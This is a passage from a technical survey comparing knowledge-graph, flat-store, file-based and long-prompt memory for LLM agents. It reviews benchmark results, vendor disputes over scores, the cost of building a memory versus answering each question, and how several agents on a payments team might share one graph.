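*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark in which two people chat about their lives. The version in common use has ten conversations with an average of 27 sessions. According to *AMA* (2026), it has 1,540 questions: 841 single-hop, 321 about dates and the order of events, 282 multi-hop, and 96 that also need general knowledge. Estimates of a conversation's average length range from about 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, so a current model can simply read a whole conversation.

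*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers hid the relevant facts in passing remarks. For example, a user may mention buying a car last month only while asking for help with car insurance. They then mixed the sessions containing these facts with unrelated ones. The S version has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question. The M version has about 500 sessions, which *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) counts as 1.0 million tokens and Wu and colleagues count as 1.5 million.

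The questions test five abilities: finding a detail, combining several sessions, keeping up with changed facts, reasoning about time, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o marks the answers, and its marks agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time. The researchers also labelled the sessions that contain the evidence, so a tester can score the search separately from the answer.

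Wu and colleagues' first results show that a memory system with perfect retrieval would have added 26 to 28 percentage points to GPT-4o's accuracy. The model answered 60.6% of the questions correctly when it read the whole S history and 87.0% when it read only the evidence sessions. With a prompt that made it take notes on each session first, it reached 64.0% and 92.4%.

Neither benchmark closely resembles the Tester's question. To answer LongMemEval's multi-session questions, a system has to gather or compare facts about one user, such as the two hobbies that led the user to join online communities. The Tester has to follow links from a test to a service to a ledger to a supplier, and the question names only the test. A graph could therefore do badly on these benchmarks and still suit the payments team, or do well without following a path.

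### The developers' claims of 2025

In January 2025, Rasmussen and colleagues reported that Zep answered 71.2% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly with GPT-4o, compared with 60.2% when the model read the full history. Zep gave the model about 1,600 tokens per question instead of 115,000. It raised the score from 45% to 62% on questions about time and from 44% to 58% on questions that draw on several sessions. On questions about what the assistant had said, Zep lowered the score from 95% to 80%.

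This shows that a small, well-chosen prompt can beat a very long one. It doesn't show that the graph was responsible, because the experiment had no flat store. In their comparison, Hu, Wei and colleagues list a score of 71.4% with GPT-4o for a flat index from Wu and colleagues on the M version, whose histories are about ten times as long. That index returned five whole sessions, far more text than Zep returned, so the two scores aren't a fair comparison either.

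Mem0's developers did compare a graph with a flat store. In April 2025 they ran their system on LoCoMo with and without its graph and had a language model judge the answers:

| Question type | Mem0, flat | Mem0, graph |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Multi-hop | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Time | 55.5% | 58.1% |
| General knowledge | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| All questions | 66.9% | 68.4% |

The graph improved answers to questions about time but worsened answers to multi-hop questions, which people usually recommend graphs for. It raised the overall score by 1.6 points, with about twice as much retrieved text. With or without the graph, the system scored below the 72.9% that GPT-4o-mini reached when it read the whole conversation.

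Zep scored 66.0% on the same test and publicly disputed the result. In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep objected that Mem0 had assigned the user's role to both speakers, which would make Zep treat them as one person with a changing identity, and had put dates in the message text instead of the field meant for them. Zep scored 75.1% in its own run, correcting an earlier claim of 84%. *LoCoMo*, by Hebb Mind, another developer of memory software, notes that a separate audit cut the 84% to 58.4%, and that Mem0 in turn accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0. Zep's scores on the same ten conversations thus ranged from about 58% to 84%, a spread many times larger than the difference Mem0 had measured between its flat and graph versions.

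Zep and Mem0 still publish conflicting figures. On LoCoMo, Zep's *Agent memory built for production* gives 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0, while a comparison page from Mem0 gives 92.5% for Mem0 and 83% for Zep. Mem0's page also compares its latest LongMemEval score, 94.4%, with a 71.2% score for Zep that comes from Zep's January 2025 test with GPT-4o.

LoCoMo can't distinguish between systems that score this high. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs found that 99 of the 1,540 reference answers were wrong and that the judge accepted up to 63% of intentionally wrong answers. With a strict judge, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%, less than Zep now claims.

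Mem0 has dropped the 2025 graph variant from its open-source software. codepointer's *Agent Memory Systems and Knowledge Graphs* dates the change to 14 April 2026. According to its migration guide, Mem0 removed about 4,000 lines of code, including every connection to an outside graph database, and kept graph memory only on its paid platform, where it is always on. In the platform's graph, entities are nodes, and Mem0 connects memories that share an entity.

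The open-source version now extracts entities from each memory. Among the memories that the similarity search finds, it raises the rank of those that share an entity with the question. For the Tester, the note about the move to ledger-v2 would get no boost because it doesn't mention the refund test. Mem0 reports that the new release raised its LoCoMo score from 71.4% to 91.6%, but too much else changed to credit the gain to dropping the graph.

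### Changing one part at a time

In a January 2026 paper, Hu, Wei and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a memory system matter. They divided such systems into four stages (extraction, indexing, retrieval and answering) and varied the choices at each stage while holding the others fixed. They also separated the text the software compares with the question from the text it then gives to the model. Many systems use the same text for both. With the two separated, the software can, for example, compare the question with an entity's description, then give the model the whole session in which the entity came up.

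They built their flat store by having a model write a summary, a list of facts and a list of keywords for each session, then embedding the three together as one vector. They compared it with three graphs. The first linked similar session notes if a model judged the link justified. The second stored triples and searched by entity name. The third added a written description to each entity and searched by those descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model, built all four memories. The table shows how often each memory's search put the right sessions in its top five results.

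| Memory | LongMemEval-S | LongMemEval-M |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of similar notes | 84.2% | 60.4% |
| Flat store | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Graph of triples | 91.2% | 66.1% |
| Graph of described entities | 93.3% | 76.6% |

The links between similar notes made the search worse because they brought in many loosely related sessions. Plain triples did slightly better than the flat store on the shorter histories and worse on the longer ones. Only the graph with descriptions beat the flat store on both.

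The relations between entities contributed little to this win. The researchers tested whether it helps to add the direct neighbors of the matched entities, and on LongMemEval-S the share of right sessions in the top five changed as follows:

| How the software ranked the sessions | Without neighbors | With neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| By the session's similarity to the question | 95.5% | 86.2% |
| By its best-matching entity | 96.4% | 95.9% |
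| By its best-matching entity, then by the number of matched entities and neighbors | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Adding neighbors never raised the share, even with the best ranking method, so the researchers chose a search that follows no edges between entities for the final comparison. It matches the question to entity descriptions and returns the sessions those entities came from. The graph works as an index of people, things and events, and its advantage probably comes from combining information about an entity from several sessions in a single description. Mem0's open-source version now uses entities in a similar way.

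### Why the graph won with sessions and lost with extracts

The final comparison used two sets of models. One had Llama-3.1-8B for both extraction and answering, with an open embedding model. The other had GPT-4o-mini for extraction, GPT-4o for answering and an OpenAI embedding model. (The results table gives GPT-4o as the answering model, but an appendix gives GPT-4o-mini.) The answering model received either five whole sessions or twenty extracted entries. Each cell below gives the flat store's score first and the graph's second.

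| History and models | Right sessions in top five | Correct answers from whole sessions | Correct answers from extracted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, Llama | 90.5% / 93.6% | 61.4% / 62.0% | 57.0% / 51.8% |
| S, GPT | 92.8% / 96.9% | 76.0% / 89.2% | 75.2% / 69.0% |
| M, Llama | 70.6% / 76.6% | 52.6% / 54.8% | 47.8% / 42.8% |
| M, GPT | 72.3% / 82.8% | 63.8% / 75.4% | 62.0% / 59.2% |

The graph found the right sessions more often in all four rows. It also led to more correct answers when the model could read those sessions, but to fewer when the model was given only the extracted entries. The graph did worse with entries mainly because each of its entries covers only one entity, while a flat entry covers a whole session and so holds much more text. With the GPT models on S, switching from sessions to entries lowered the flat store's accuracy by less than one point and the graph's by 20.

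A graph built this way is therefore better used to find the original text than to replace it. A team that returns only node descriptions to keep prompts short may do better with flat notes.

The graph also gained more than the flat store from the stronger models. When the models answered from whole sessions of S, the graph led by 0.6 points with Llama and 13.2 with the GPT models. Hu, Wei and colleagues conclude that building a graph demands more of the extracting model, which has to identify entities, relations and descriptions, while a flat store needs only notes. This is plausible, but the two set-ups use different extracting, embedding and answering models, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to the extractor.

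The 13.2-point lead is also hard to explain by better search alone. The researchers scored search only on questions whose answers lay in the user's messages, and judging by their percentages, there seem to be 419 of these. If so, the graph's search succeeded on 406 questions and the flat store's on 389, a difference of 17. But the model answered 66 more of the 500 questions correctly with the graph. On M, by contrast, the graph led by 10.5 points in search and 11.6 points in answers, as one would expect if the model answered correctly because it had the right sessions.

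Part of the difference could come from the other sessions in the prompt. In one example, a user asks how long they have kept up a daily tidying routine. Both searches found the June session that mentions three weeks and the September session that mentions four, but Llama answered "4 weeks" with the graph's results and "at least 3 weeks" with the flat store's. In another example, both searches found the session in which the user upgraded to 500 Mbps internet, but Llama answered correctly only with the flat store's results. The graph's results included more sessions full of dates. These cases show that irrelevant text from either store can change a small model's answer.

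A better flat store was available than the one in this comparison. The researchers did not let either design compare the question with the raw sessions. When they let a flat store search the raw sessions as well as its extracted notes, its search matched the graph's with Llama on both S and M, and its answers from whole sessions were 1.4 to 1.8 points better. With the GPT models, the graph still gave better answers, by 13.6 points on S and 9.4 on M. The graph's lead on M shrinks to 4 points against the 71.4% that Wu and colleagues' flat index reached with GPT-4o and a different embedding model.

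Results on HaluMem, the test with invented users, were also mixed. When the model received only extracted entries, the flat store answered more questions correctly with Llama (58.6% to 49.4%), while the graph did better with the GPT models (63.2% to 56.5%). But a simpler flat store that kept every summary, fact and keyword as a separate entry reached 66.4% with the GPT models. The researchers had chosen combined entries for the main flat store partly because they worked better on LongMemEval. A graph can therefore look better on one benchmark because the flat store it is compared with was tuned for another.

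### Twelve systems on the same tests

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared 12 existing memory systems across 11 datasets. They also tested two baselines, a plain embedding search and a model that reads the full history. Two of the 12 systems, Zep and Cognee, are clearly knowledge graphs. Cognee extracts triples according to a schema and searches by matching the question to triples and following their links.

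No design did best on every test. On LongMemEval, Zep answered the most questions correctly, 48.0% as judged by GPT-5.4. On LoCoMo, MemOS, which combines embedding search with filters and a graph database, matched the reference answer exactly most often, at 11.5%. Two of the study's authors also worked on MemOS.

DB-Bench, in which an agent carries out a series of changes to a database, is the closest of the three to the payments team's work. The graphs did not score highest on it. Reading the full history gave the most exact matches (48.2%), and MemoChat, which keeps structured notes on each topic in the prompt, completed the most tasks (55.4%). Zhou and colleagues explain that later steps depend on earlier changes and their order, which a trace of the work preserves.

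The graphs did best on facts that change. The table gives the share of LongMemEval answers that contained the reference answer word for word.

| System | Changed facts | Reasoning about time |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 44.4% | 13.3% |
| Cognee | 37.8% | 18.7% |
| MemoryOS | 35.6% | 16.0% |
| MemTree | 31.1% | 8.0% |
| Full history | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Embedding search | 20.0% | 10.7% |
| Mem0 | 15.6% | 10.7% |

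Zep marks old facts as expired, and it scored more than twice as high as either reference point on questions about changed facts. This fits the purpose of its design, though MemoryOS came close to Cognee without a knowledge graph. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 45 questions about changed facts and 75 about time. If those are the sample sizes, Zep answered 20 questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 9 for the full history. Cognee's lead on time would be 14 to 9, which could easily be chance.

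The study's tables don't support the claim in its summary that graph methods struggle with questions about time. Cognee scored highest on LongMemEval's time questions, and its answers to LoCoMo's time questions overlapped most with the reference answers. Zep was weaker on both. These results suggest that the two graph systems differed from each other as much as from the other systems.

Links between entries seemed to help find scattered or old evidence. On LoCoMo, A-Mem, which stores linked notes, had 69.5% of the needed evidence in its top five results and 85.9% in its top ten. SimpleMem, which compresses conversations into short entries without links, was best at putting one relevant entry first but fell behind when the search could return more. The plain embedding search got worse fastest as the evidence lay further back. Its answers scored 37.1 out of 100 for overlap with the reference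 when the evidence was recent and 7.4 when it was furthest back, while Cognee and some hybrids held up much better.

These systems differ in many ways besides their links, so Zhou and colleagues also changed one component at a time. On LoCoMo, Mem0 scored 6.5 out of 100 with its graph store and 6.2 without it. This is weak evidence about graphs, because both scores are so low that something else was probably wrong. In Mem0's own 2025 tests, the flat version scored between 29 and 49 on the same measure, depending on question type.

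In a more informative experiment, LightMem scored 38.9 when it stored users' messages verbatim and 15.6 when it replaced each session with a summary. Making MemTree's hierarchy deeper added only half a point. The amount of original text the system kept mattered far more than how it arranged that text. This fits Hu, Wei and colleagues' LongMemEval results, in which the graph led to more correct answers only when the model could read whole sessions.

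### Local and global maintenance

Zhou and colleagues also measured the time each system needed per question, including a share of the time spent building the memory. They compared this with a quality score that averages six measures from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, each rescaled so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100.

| System | Seconds per question | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 3.7 | 48.3 |
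| MemTree | 15.9 | 63.5 |
| A-Mem | 17.9 | 57.7 |
| MemoryOS | 28.6 | 82.0 |
| Mem0 | 35.9 | 21.4 |
| Cognee | 116.5 | Above 84 |
| Zep | 155.1 | Above 84 |

They conclude that the overhead depends less on whether a memory has structure than on how much of it the software revises after each new entry. MemTree maintains its memory locally, rewriting only the summaries above the new item. Global maintenance reorganizes large parts of the memory or keeps several stores synchronized, and its overhead grows with the size of the memory.

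In the payments graph, the Coder's message about ledger-v2 requires a new edge, an end date on the old one and perhaps a new summary for the payments service. A local system makes only these updates, while a global one might also regroup every service and supplier in the graph, although almost nothing about them has changed.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 12 systems differ in extraction and search as well as maintenance, and no experiment in the study changed the scope of maintenance alone. The two knowledge graphs had the best quality scores in the table. They scored a few points higher than MemoryOS but took four to five times as long, and whether the gain is worth the extra time depends on how often a team queries each stored fact.

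## What graph memory costs, and the case for plain files and long prompts

Building a graph takes many model calls, while searching it usually takes few or none, so its cost per question depends on how many questions it answers. A team can avoid the building cost by putting the whole history into every prompt, or by keeping notes in plain files that agents search when they need to. Both cost little to set up but more per question than searching a graph.

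### Six set-ups with the same agent

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off, once with each of six memory set-ups. Only HippoRAG 2 used a graph. Mem0 extracts short facts, and Letta has an agent that edits its own notes. MilaMem, the researchers' own flat store, keeps each message as written and searches by keyword and embedding. The "recent history" set-up puts the newest messages into the prompt, up to roughly 120,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

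| Set-up | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM 100K | BEAM 500K | BEAM 1M | STALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| Recent history | 93.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 31.4 | 29.9 | 69.8 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 43.9 | 45.9 | 36.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 56.5 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

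HippoRAG 2 scored highest on all three sizes of BEAM, which have conversations of 100,000, 500,000 and a million tokens. At 500,000 it beat a prompt containing only recent history by 27 points, but that prompt left out about three quarters of the conversation. The result shows that graph search beats cutting off older text, but not whether it beats reading the whole conversation, which a model with a million-token window could have done.

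Putting recent history in the prompt did best on LoCoMo, whose conversations easily fit there, and on STALE, where a later remark implicitly makes an earlier one out of date. HippoRAG 2 has no step that marks old facts as expired, and a search may return only one of the two remarks, whereas a long prompt usually includes both.

The comparison with MilaMem, a flat store, is more informative about graphs. HippoRAG 2 led MilaMem by 1.5 to 6 points on BEAM, tied with it on STALE and trailed it by 2 points on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, HippoRAG 2 scored 94% and MilaMem 75%, the kind of gain people expect from a graph. But HippoRAG 2 also gave the model four times as much text on LoCoMo. It returned up to ten whole sessions per question from conversations that average only 27 sessions, so its search did not have to be very selective.

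Differences of a few points could easily change with other settings. Mem0's *ai memory benchmarks in 2026* (2026) reports a score of 64.1% for Mem0 on the million-token version of BEAM, compared with 44.9% in HEAMS. Goel and colleagues used a common interface that returned ten memories per question. They describe Mem0 as updating and removing records, which the company's own software stopped doing in April.

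### How many questions pay for a graph?

The running times in HEAMS include the time to build the memory, divided by the number of questions, but the cost figures cover only the model that answers the questions, not the model calls that build the memory.

| Set-up | Seconds per question, LongMemEval | Seconds per question, LoCoMo | Answering cost, LongMemEval | Answering cost, LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
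| Recent history | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.55¢ | 1.96¢ |
| Mem0 | 813 | 3.2 | 0.04¢ | 0.03¢ |
| Letta | 106 | 9.7 | 0.07¢ | 0.08¢ |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,533 | 4.3 | 0.14¢ | 0.19¢ |
| MilaMem | 571 | 6.8 | 0.09¢ | 0.05¢ |

HippoRAG 2 took 1,533 seconds per question on LongMemEval and 4.33 on LoCoMo, although it did the same kind of work on both. Each LongMemEval question has its own history, so the time per question includes building a whole graph. In LoCoMo, an average of 154 questions share each conversation, so the total is 154 × 4.33 = 667 seconds per conversation, including the answers. If 154 questions had shared each LongMemEval history and each answer had taken two seconds, the time would have been about 12 seconds per question.

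Spreading a one-time cost over many uses in this way is called amortization. Let B be the cost of building the graph, f the cost of answering one question without it and g the cost with it. Answering n questions costs nf without the graph and B + ng with it. The graph is cheaper if nf > B + ng, which means

n > B / (f − g)

provided that f is greater than g. Otherwise, the graph never pays for itself.

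HEAMS doesn't report B in money, but its answering costs show how large B could be. On LoCoMo, HippoRAG 2 saved 1.77 cents per question compared with recent history, or $2.72 over 154 questions, so building the graph saves money if it costs less than $2.72 per conversation. On LongMemEval, it saved 2.4 cents on the only question. Building the graph requires reading the whole history at least once, and a single prompt of that length cost 2.55 cents, so the graph almost certainly lost money there unless a cheaper model built it.

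These figures favor the graph because they seem to leave out prompt caching. When several prompts begin with the same text, a provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both charged a tenth of the normal price for reused text. In HEAMS, recent history cost the same per token on LoCoMo, where the questions could share a cached conversation, as on LongMemEval, where they could not. With a 90% discount, recent history would have cost about 0.20 cents per LoCoMo question, nearly the same as HippoRAG 2. With f and g that close, no realistic number of questions would recover the cost of the graph.

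Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, measured the effect of caching for Mem0's flat store, using LongMemEval histories of about 100,000 tokens. Building the memory cost 4.35 cents per history and each question cost 0.13 cents. Reading the full history with GPT-5-mini cost 2.65 cents for the first question and 0.36 cents for each later one. Without caching, the formula gives

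4.35 / (2.65 − 0.13) = 1.7

so the memory would pay for itself with the second question. With caching, it took ten.

The cheaper answers from the memory were also less accurate, with 49.0% correct compared with 82.4% for the full history. After 20 questions the memory had cost 26% less in total, but the full history was still cheaper per correct answer, at about 0.57 cents compared with 0.71. On these figures, the memory would become cheaper per correct answer only after about 37 questions.

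Caching doesn't help every team. The discount applies only while the provider still holds the earlier text, and only if the beginning of the prompt hasn't changed. A team whose agent asks one question on Monday and another on Thursday may pay full price both times.

A memory that agents keep using also has to take in new messages. If m new messages arrive for every question, and each costs b to add to the graph, then the graph saves money in the long run only if

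f − g > mb

The payments team's graph would meet this condition more easily if it stored only decisions and supplier changes than if it processed every line of test output. f also rises as the history grows, so a graph that is too expensive in March may be worthwhile by December.

In *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026), Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared the cost of resending the full transcript with the cost of memories that grow during a conversation of up to 400 turns. With an open model, gpt-oss-20b, and messages of 200 tokens, Mastra Observational Memory, which condenses the conversation into notes, was cheaper from the start. Mem0 became cheaper at turn 82. Hindsight, the closest of the three to a graph because it stores facts as nodes, became cheaper at turn 356. In some other settings Hindsight never became cheaper, and with short messages it cost up to 3.3 times as much as resending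 the transcript.

The researchers also fitted a formula for tokens per turn as a power of the conversation's length. According to their exponents, a conversation ten times as long uses about nine times as many tokens per turn with the full transcript, 2.6 times as many with Hindsight and 1.2 times as many with Mem0. The formula predicted the transcript's token use to within a few percent but missed Hindsight's by almost half, so a team would have to measure Hindsight's token use on its own messages.

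Memory can also expose private information or keep what a user wants it to forget. Goel and colleagues had an agent write 729 emails and messages from a memory that included details unsuitable for the recipient. With HippoRAG 2, 95% of the messages were helpful and 72% revealed at least one unsuitable detail. With recent history instead of the graph, 69% did, so the graph probably wasn't the cause. HippoRAG 2 also carried out none of 100 requests to forget a fact, because it deletes only text that matches exactly. MilaMem carried out 47. These tests all used one user's private memory, so they can't show whether a team's shared graph would reveal one member's information to another.

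### Do stronger models still need a graph?

Kellogg's objection to graphs is broader than their cost. He cites "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that the AI methods that win in the long run are those that improve as computing power grows. Kellogg reasons that if a new model is twice as good, an agent built on it should be too. A graph with a hand-designed schema may not improve with the model, because its categories stay the same. He compares such a schema to code that accumulates special cases until no one can keep it all in their head.

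If the payments graph has no relation for faults, even a better model can't record the rounding error there, though it can use the error straight away if it reads the original message.

Large gains from stronger reading models support this objection. In *Beyond the Context Window*, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-OSS-120B read the same full LongMemEval histories. GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-OSS-120B answered 48.2%, slightly less than GPT-5-mini did with Mem0's extracted facts. In HEAMS, by contrast, Mem0 scored higher (71.0%) than recent history (51.0%). The two studies used different models and set up Mem0 differently, but both suggest that how well a long prompt works depends on the model reading it.

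However, in the tests by Hu, Wei and colleagues, the graph gained more from stronger models than the flat store did. The objection is strongest against schemas that people write by hand and weaker against systems such as HippoRAG 2, in which a model names the relations itself. A team that has kept the original messages can rebuild such a graph with a newer model.

Kellogg's own graph of AI news has 12 types of entity and 21 types of relation, so he still had to design a schema. But he stores only observations, such as who reported what, and leaves judging what is true until someone asks a question. A better model can then reach a better judgment from the same records.

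His main reason for using a graph is completeness. Models are bad at listing every case, he writes, and do much better when someone gives them the list. An agent that rereads a journal to find all observations of one kind may find a different set each time. For example, if the payments company wants to retire ledger-v1, it needs the name of every service that still depends on it. A program can find them without a model by following every current "depends_on" edge into ledger-v1. An agent reading notes may miss the one that says only "still on the old ledger". The graph's list is complete only if extraction recorded every dependency, but it is the same on every run.

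Kellogg gives the example of ARTEX, a hacking tool that keeps one graph of assets, such as servers and applications, and another of its goals and findings. It uses them to test every asset for every possible weakness. Kellogg notes that these are not strictly knowledge graphs, but their value also comes from the list, which lets the tool find what it hasn't tried yet. He adds that running code over a graph is far cheaper and faster than calling a model.

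### Searching plain files

Coding agents already search files, often with `grep`, a command that lists every line containing a given text. If the payments team keeps its notes as text files in a Git repository, which records every change, the Tester can reach Basalt without a graph by searching for one name after another.

But a search for "payments-service" misses a note that says "payment svc". The Tester can try again with "payment", but each retry takes another model call.

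Dosu's *Agent Memory* (2026), a webinar by a company that sells knowledge software for agents and developers, advises most teams to start with a Git repository and see where it breaks. Several tests support starting with files:

- Letta reported in August 2025 that an agent with the conversations stored in a file scored 74.0% on LoCoMo and beat specialized memory tools. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether a file system is all an agent needs. The company sells an agent platform, so it has an interest in the answer.
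- *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared `grep` with embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions, using Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and a custom agent. When the results went straight into the prompt, `grep` led to more correct answers with every combination of agent and model. The paper limits this conclusion to questions about long conversations, and it didn't test a graph.
- *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark of memory search, found that an agent using `grep` was the best at finding the relevant LoCoMo messages. It relied on a much larger model than the embedding methods did.

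In the third test, the agent used an average of 80,300 tokens for a single-hop question and 208,600 for a multi-hop question, several times the length of an entire LoCoMo conversation. The totals are high partly because every new search sends the model the whole exchange so far. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that searching files took 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their cost across its benchmarks. On one set of files, agents needed 3 to 6 searches when all the files were in one folder with readable names, and 7 to 16 when they were in nested folders with random identifiers as names.

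Well-organized files reduce the number of tokens an agent uses to find information, but they don't seem to improve its answers. *Librarian Agents* (2026) tested 435 questions on collections that agents had sorted into folders, using three arrangements. With the original folders, the agent answered 55.9% correctly and used about 3,600 tokens on navigation. With the folder structure flattened, it answered 57.7% correctly but used 5,500 tokens. With the contents shuffled among the folders, accuracy fell to 51.7%. That drop is only somewhat larger than the margin of error, but it makes sense, because a misleading folder sends an agent to the wrong place, as a wrong edge does in a graph.

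*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reached a similar result on long conversations and simulated physical tasks. Organizing the files roughly halved the cost of searching large stores but did not improve any agent's answers. As the stores grew, only the strongest model kept them organized.

That upkeep is the main weakness of plain files. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for AI agents, says that people can read, edit and version files directly. But a file gradually fills with old decisions, duplicates and guesses, and becomes harder to trust. An agent can clean this up by writing a document for each topic, as in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026). The software checks that each document's references to the original evidence are valid, but can't check that the document describes the evidence correctly. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026)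 avoids the problem by keeping the full history and searching it without an index, so the agent has to sort out contradictions whenever it searches.

Most of these tests use conversations or general web research. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in a professional setting, where an agent answers questions about digital models of buildings. For example, the agent may have to combine the area of a wall, given in the building model, with the carbon emissions of its material, mentioned only in a chat weeks earlier. The benchmark has 143 such tasks and 4,016 earlier chat sessions. Among the embedding stores, graphs and plain files tested, the best system answered only 32.4% of the questions correctly. Accuracy stayed below 60% even when the researchers stored only the messages that mattered or used a stronger model to answer. The systems often found notes on the right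 topic, but the notes were incomplete or had split a fact into pieces.

For teams that mainly need current documentation, AAIF suggests search with good labels, such as each document's date and status, because a graph adds machinery for identifying entities and tracking dates. It considers a temporal graph easier to justify when agents need the history of relationships. The payments team needs that history to settle a dispute over an old refund. With three services and two ledgers, a dated line in a text file is enough. If there were hundreds of services that changed suppliers every few months, an agent would have to find and order many lines for every dispute, whereas a single query by date to a temporal graph could return the answer.

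## How several agents write to and read from one graph

The work of building a graph is worthwhile sooner when several agents search it, because the team builds it once and every agent can use it. But the agents also write to it, often without knowing what the others are doing, so the team has to decide which agents add facts and what the software does when two agents disagree.

### Messages or a shared store

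Without a shared store, agents share information through messages. On 10 March the Coder would send its note about ledger-v2 to the Researcher and the Tester. The note would enter both agents' prompts whether or not they needed it, and every later model call in those sessions would process it again. If the Coder writes to a shared graph instead, the team extracts the triple once, and another agent processes it only when a search returns it.

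The difference is largest for long documents that the software keeps resending. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, gives the example of five agents that work for 50 steps with an 8,192-token plan in every prompt:

5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens

If the plan changes twice, and each agent fetches it at the start and after each change, the total is 5 × 3 × 8,192 = 122,880 tokens. In Parakhin's simulations with similarly rare changes, fetching on demand saved 95% of the tokens. The simulations involved no real agents, and prompt caching would make the difference in cost smaller.

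Fetching on demand also has a risk, because an agent may not know it should ask. If the Tester already has Onyx in its context as the supplier, it has no reason to search again. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off with two terms from inventory management, the "carrying cost" of text that takes up room in the prompt and the "stockout cost" of lacking a fact when a decision depends on it. The graph database company Neo4j warns in its developer guide *Cross-agent memory sharing* that shared records "do not guarantee that every agent immediately holds the same context". Agents may search different parts of the graph, reuse old results, or read before the software has finished processing a new entry.

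Some designs combine the two methods. Letta's *Shared memory* describes blocks of text that appear in several agents' prompts, so an update reaches all of them, but the whole block uses tokens in each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a blackboard design, in which a controller monitors the shared store and activates an agent when the information that agent needs has arrived. Among the designs compared in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the blackboard team used the second-fewest tokens on a set of mathematics problems.

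A shared store helps most when an agent joins late. Suppose an Auditor joins the payments team in April, having received none of the March messages. It can look up in the graph which ledger the service uses and when that changed. Otherwise, another agent would have to forward or summarize the messages, and that agent may have started a new session since. But the Auditor can learn from the graph only what the others recorded there, so a reason the Coder mentioned only in a message is still missing.

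### Private graphs, a common graph, or both

If each agent keeps a private graph, the three facts that connect the refund test to Basalt are split up. The Tester has the test's link to the payments service, the Coder has the move to ledger-v2, and the Researcher has the supplier. No agent can follow the whole path, so the Tester has to message both colleagues. Several agents may also extract the same fact, and each may later miss the same update. But agents can write without waiting for each other, and their searches return only entries related to their own work.

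One common graph contains the whole path and needs to store each fact only once. Every agent can read a new fact within seconds, but every search has to sort through the whole team's entries. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists synchronization overhead, stale shared state and noise as the drawbacks of too much centralization.

In the mixed layout, private graphs feed a common one, as in *MemCo* and *OpenKAGE*. The common graph stays smaller, but some facts exist twice, and agents share others late or never. Both kinds of graph can be stored in one database. In Graphiti, a developer gives each node and edge a group label, and a search can cover one group or several, according to Zep's *Graph namespacing*. The groups are isolated, so a path from the Tester's group into the team's would probably need a copy of payments-service in both.

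Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, compared the three layouts on 100 coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open model. On a measure that combines task results with the quality of communication, private memories scored 49.4, a common memory 48.6, no memory 48.0 and the mixed layout 46.9. The researchers think that agents with different roles retrieved experience that didn't suit them. The differences are small, and the memory held episodes and working procedures, not a graph of facts. Facts may be easier to share, because the name of the ledger's supplier is the same for every agent, while a debugging routine may help only the agent that debugs.

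### Who writes to the common graph

| Route | Duplication | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent writes | Highest, since two agents can create the same node at once | Seconds | Extraction and a comparison with existing entries for every write |
| A curator agent writes | Low, if the curator recognizes different names for one thing | As long as the curator's queue | An extra model call for each submission or batch |
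| Software merges private graphs periodically | Low after a merge, but copies build up between merges | Up to the whole interval | Fewer, larger model calls |

When every agent writes, the software can check for duplicates as they arrive, but Neo4j cautions that this may not merge simultaneous writes correctly. It advises developers to decide which application owns each update. Letta gives similar advice for its text blocks. Agents can safely add new text at the same time, and an edit to a specific passage fails if that passage has changed. But when two agents rewrite a whole block, the later version overwrites the earlier one, so Letta recommends that one agent do the heavy editing while the others only add text.

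A curator can also check a claim before admitting it. In *MemGraphRAG*, which builds a graph from documents, when a new triple contradicts existing ones, one agent retrieves the original sources of both. This takes more work than checking for duplicates, and the new fact stays out of the graph until the check is done.

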